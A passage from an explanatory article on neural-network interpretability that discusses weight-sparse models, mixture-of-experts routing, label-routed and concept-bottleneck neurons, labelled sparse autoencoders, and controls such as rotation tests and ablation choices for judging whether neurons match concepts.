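| Pythia with 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The gap between sparse and dense models is large and holds on new text, but the test is harder for a dense model. A neuron in a dense model receives the same information through hundreds of weights, so removing one does almost nothing and leaves little to describe. Dividing a clear computation among 1,000 small weights would lower the score without making the neuron less clear. Even in Gao's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some may have a meaning that the rules can't express, since most rules look at only one token or its neighbours.

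Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Gao's model that is active mostly on numbers. The neuron has nine nonzero incoming weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. "Detects numbers" is a fair label for the neuron as a whole, but explaining how the model distinguishes 7 from 700 would require describing the individual weights.

### Many small experts

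A mixture of experts selects which weights to use for each token, whereas the sparse models above use all of their nonzero weights on every token. It replaces an MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, usually one matrix, scores the experts for the current token, and only those with the highest scores run. The model weights their outputs by the scores and adds them to the residual stream.

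If the router sends French text and Python code to different experts, no neuron has to respond to both. The two features can't interfere inside the block, even if each expert uses all its weights. Gao and colleagues propose this as a second way to discourage superposition. In their experiments, sparser weights allowed more units to be active at once before the units became polysemantic. By analogy, they expect experts to allow more nonzero weights, but they have not tested this.

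Experts fit current hardware much better than scattered weights do. In a block with 8,192 neurons and a residual stream of 1,024 coordinates, the two matrices require about 16.8 million multiplications per token. If the neurons are divided into 1,024 experts of eight and only four experts run at a time, the 32 active neurons need about 66,000 multiplications. The router needs about a million more to score the experts, so the total is about one-fifteenth of the original. The router needs more multiplications as the experts get smaller. With one neuron per expert, scoring all 8,192 experts would take half as many multiplications as the original block.

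Efficiency also conflicts with giving rare concepts their own experts. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly, so that no expert goes unused. In the example, each expert would then process about 0.4% of tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would make up only about one in 3,900 of the tokens its expert processes, so the expert must also handle many other concepts. These may be related, but spreading tokens evenly gives no reason to expect that.

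An expert devoted to French may still have no single neuron for French. Each of its eight neurons could respond to several features of French text, such as verb endings and place names. The concept of French would then match the whole expert, or the router's score for it, and there would still be superposition within the expert.

### Routing by labels

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) go further by using labels to choose which neurons run. They worked with images rather than text. They added a three-layer network to CLIP, a model of images and captions, and divided the new network's neurons into groups, one for each broad category of image. An image of a dog goes only to the dog group, and the groups share no weights.

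Each layer learns without a signal from later layers. The network adds the CLIP vectors of two images, and the layer learns to be strongly active if both come from the same category and weakly active otherwise. Tang and colleagues report that neurons in the first layer respond to particular objects, those in the second to objects with a common function, such as padlocks and chains, and those in the third to surroundings such as water.

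Tang and colleagues' test of monosemanticity is weak. For each neuron, a language model described what the 20 most activating images had in common, and two models judged whether the description fitted each image, which it did in about 83% of cases. But the judges saw only images that activated the neuron, so a description as vague as "an outdoor scene" could score 100%. The researchers had also picked the 430 neurons beforehand because each neuron's top images were similar to one another.

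The labels guarantee part of the result, because a neuron in the dog group can't respond to violins if violins never reach it. Finding out what the neuron has learned would require sending it violins as well.

When trained from scratch as classifiers, these networks are less accurate than ones trained by backpropagation, the standard method. The gap was small on handwritten digits (98.4% against 98.8%) but larger on CIFAR-10 (75.8% against 87.9%) and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph (49.9% against 65.9%). These results reflect the whole method, including the layer-by-layer learning, so they don't show how much routing by labels alone would reduce accuracy.

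### Units with assigned concepts

Labels can also attach a concept to one particular unit. In a concept bottleneck, a layer consists of named units, and everything that the output depends on must pass through them. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × labelling loss

where the second term is high if the unit named "French" is inactive on French text or active on other text, and λ sets its weight.

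A labelled unit can be very useful, but its match with a concept isn't evidence that neurons tend to match concepts under ordinary training, because the developers imposed the match. If they had instead chosen a random direction in the layer and penalised the model whenever that direction failed to track French, the model would probably have learned to represent French along that direction.

Researchers can also add labelled units to a finished model. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) describes two kinds of sparse autoencoder that do this. Sparse Conditioned Autoencoders reserve one unit for a labelled concept, and Guided SAEs are trained to concentrate chosen concepts in a few units. Both keep many other units, and neither requires retraining the language model.

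Drechsel and Herbold themselves learned a single feature for each concept from pairs such as "she" and "he" in the same sentence. On 15 tasks and ten language models, they compared six methods, which combine three kinds of data with two ways of extracting a feature. The data were the model's activations, the slopes of its loss with respect to those activations, or the slopes with respect to its weights. From these they either took the average difference between the two words or trained a unit with one number in the middle,

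z = tanh(w · S + b)

where S is the data for one example, w a list of learned weights and b a bias. A decoder then had to reconstruct the difference between the two words from z alone.

Features from activations were best at detecting a concept, and features from slopes were best at changing the model's behaviour. The trained unit was consistently worse than the simple average at detection and not consistently better at changing behaviour. A unit that reliably follows its label may therefore be a poor choice for changing what the model does.

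### How information leaks around a label

A labelled unit can match its label and also encode other information. For example, if a unit for favourable sentiment counts as correct whenever it is above 0.5 on favourable text and below 0.5 on unfavourable text, its exact value on either side of 0.5 can vary with something other than sentiment.

| Text | Value of the unit |
|---|---|
| Unfavourable, English | 0.1 |
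| Unfavourable, French | 0.2 |
| Favourable, English | 0.8 |
| Favourable, French | 0.9 |

The unit is always right, but a later layer can detect the language of the text from small differences in the unit's value. If the model has no other unit for French, the prediction loss may encourage this. Rounding the value to 0 or 1 would prevent it, but would also erase the difference between mild and enthusiastic praise.

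Information about a labelled concept can also leak into a language model's unlabelled units, which is harder to prevent. A practical design needs some of these units because nobody can list every concept needed to predict text. The labelling loss doesn't stop them from representing favourable sentiment too. Penalising them whenever a classifier can detect a labelled concept in their activations could remove useful information. For example, if the concept were French, removing everything that indicates French would also remove French place names, which help to predict French text.

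### Checks on a model trained this way

A rotation control shows whether training has made the neurons special, but researchers have to adapt it to the training method. In a weight-sparse model, they should rotate the residual stream as well as the MLP activations. De Varda and colleagues found only a small advantage for the native axes in the residual streams of ordinary models. If the argument about the number of connections is right, the advantage should be much larger in weight-sparse models.

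In a model with experts, rotating a whole block mixes the neurons that ran with thousands of zeros from experts that did not, so the native axes may do better than the rotated ones because of the routing alone. Rotating each expert separately shows whether its individual neurons also have an advantage. For labelled units, the test should leave out the labelled concepts, which the units will match if the training worked, and use concepts that had no labels.

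Ablation needs similar care. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* notes that the replacement value determines what is being tested. Zeros test whether a circuit can produce the whole behaviour. Averages over the task's sentences, as used for the agreement circuits, test only whether it can make the distinction. Averages over general text, such as Gao's, come closer to testing the whole behaviour.

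The replication suggests several precautions against circuits that look better than they are. Researchers can search for a nonsense behaviour with the same method, repeat the search from different starting points, and compare each unit's activations before and after pruning. The final test should use examples that distinguish between rules that agree on the search examples. For instance, sentences with two women distinguish between the two pronoun rules. It also helps to remove random subsets of the units outside the circuit instead of all of them at once, since a circuit that works only when all the other units are removed is probably not how the model works.

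These methods can leave part of the model without labels or clear meanings. SoLU hid unaligned features in weak activations, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. Researchers can measure what this part contributes by replacing its activations with their average values and testing how much worse the model predicts ordinary text, not only the sentences of a chosen task.

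The decisive experiment for a labelled concept is to fit a classifier without the labelled unit, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment neuron. If a classifier finds French almost as well without the unit labelled "French", a developer can't count on switching off that unit to stop the model from using French.
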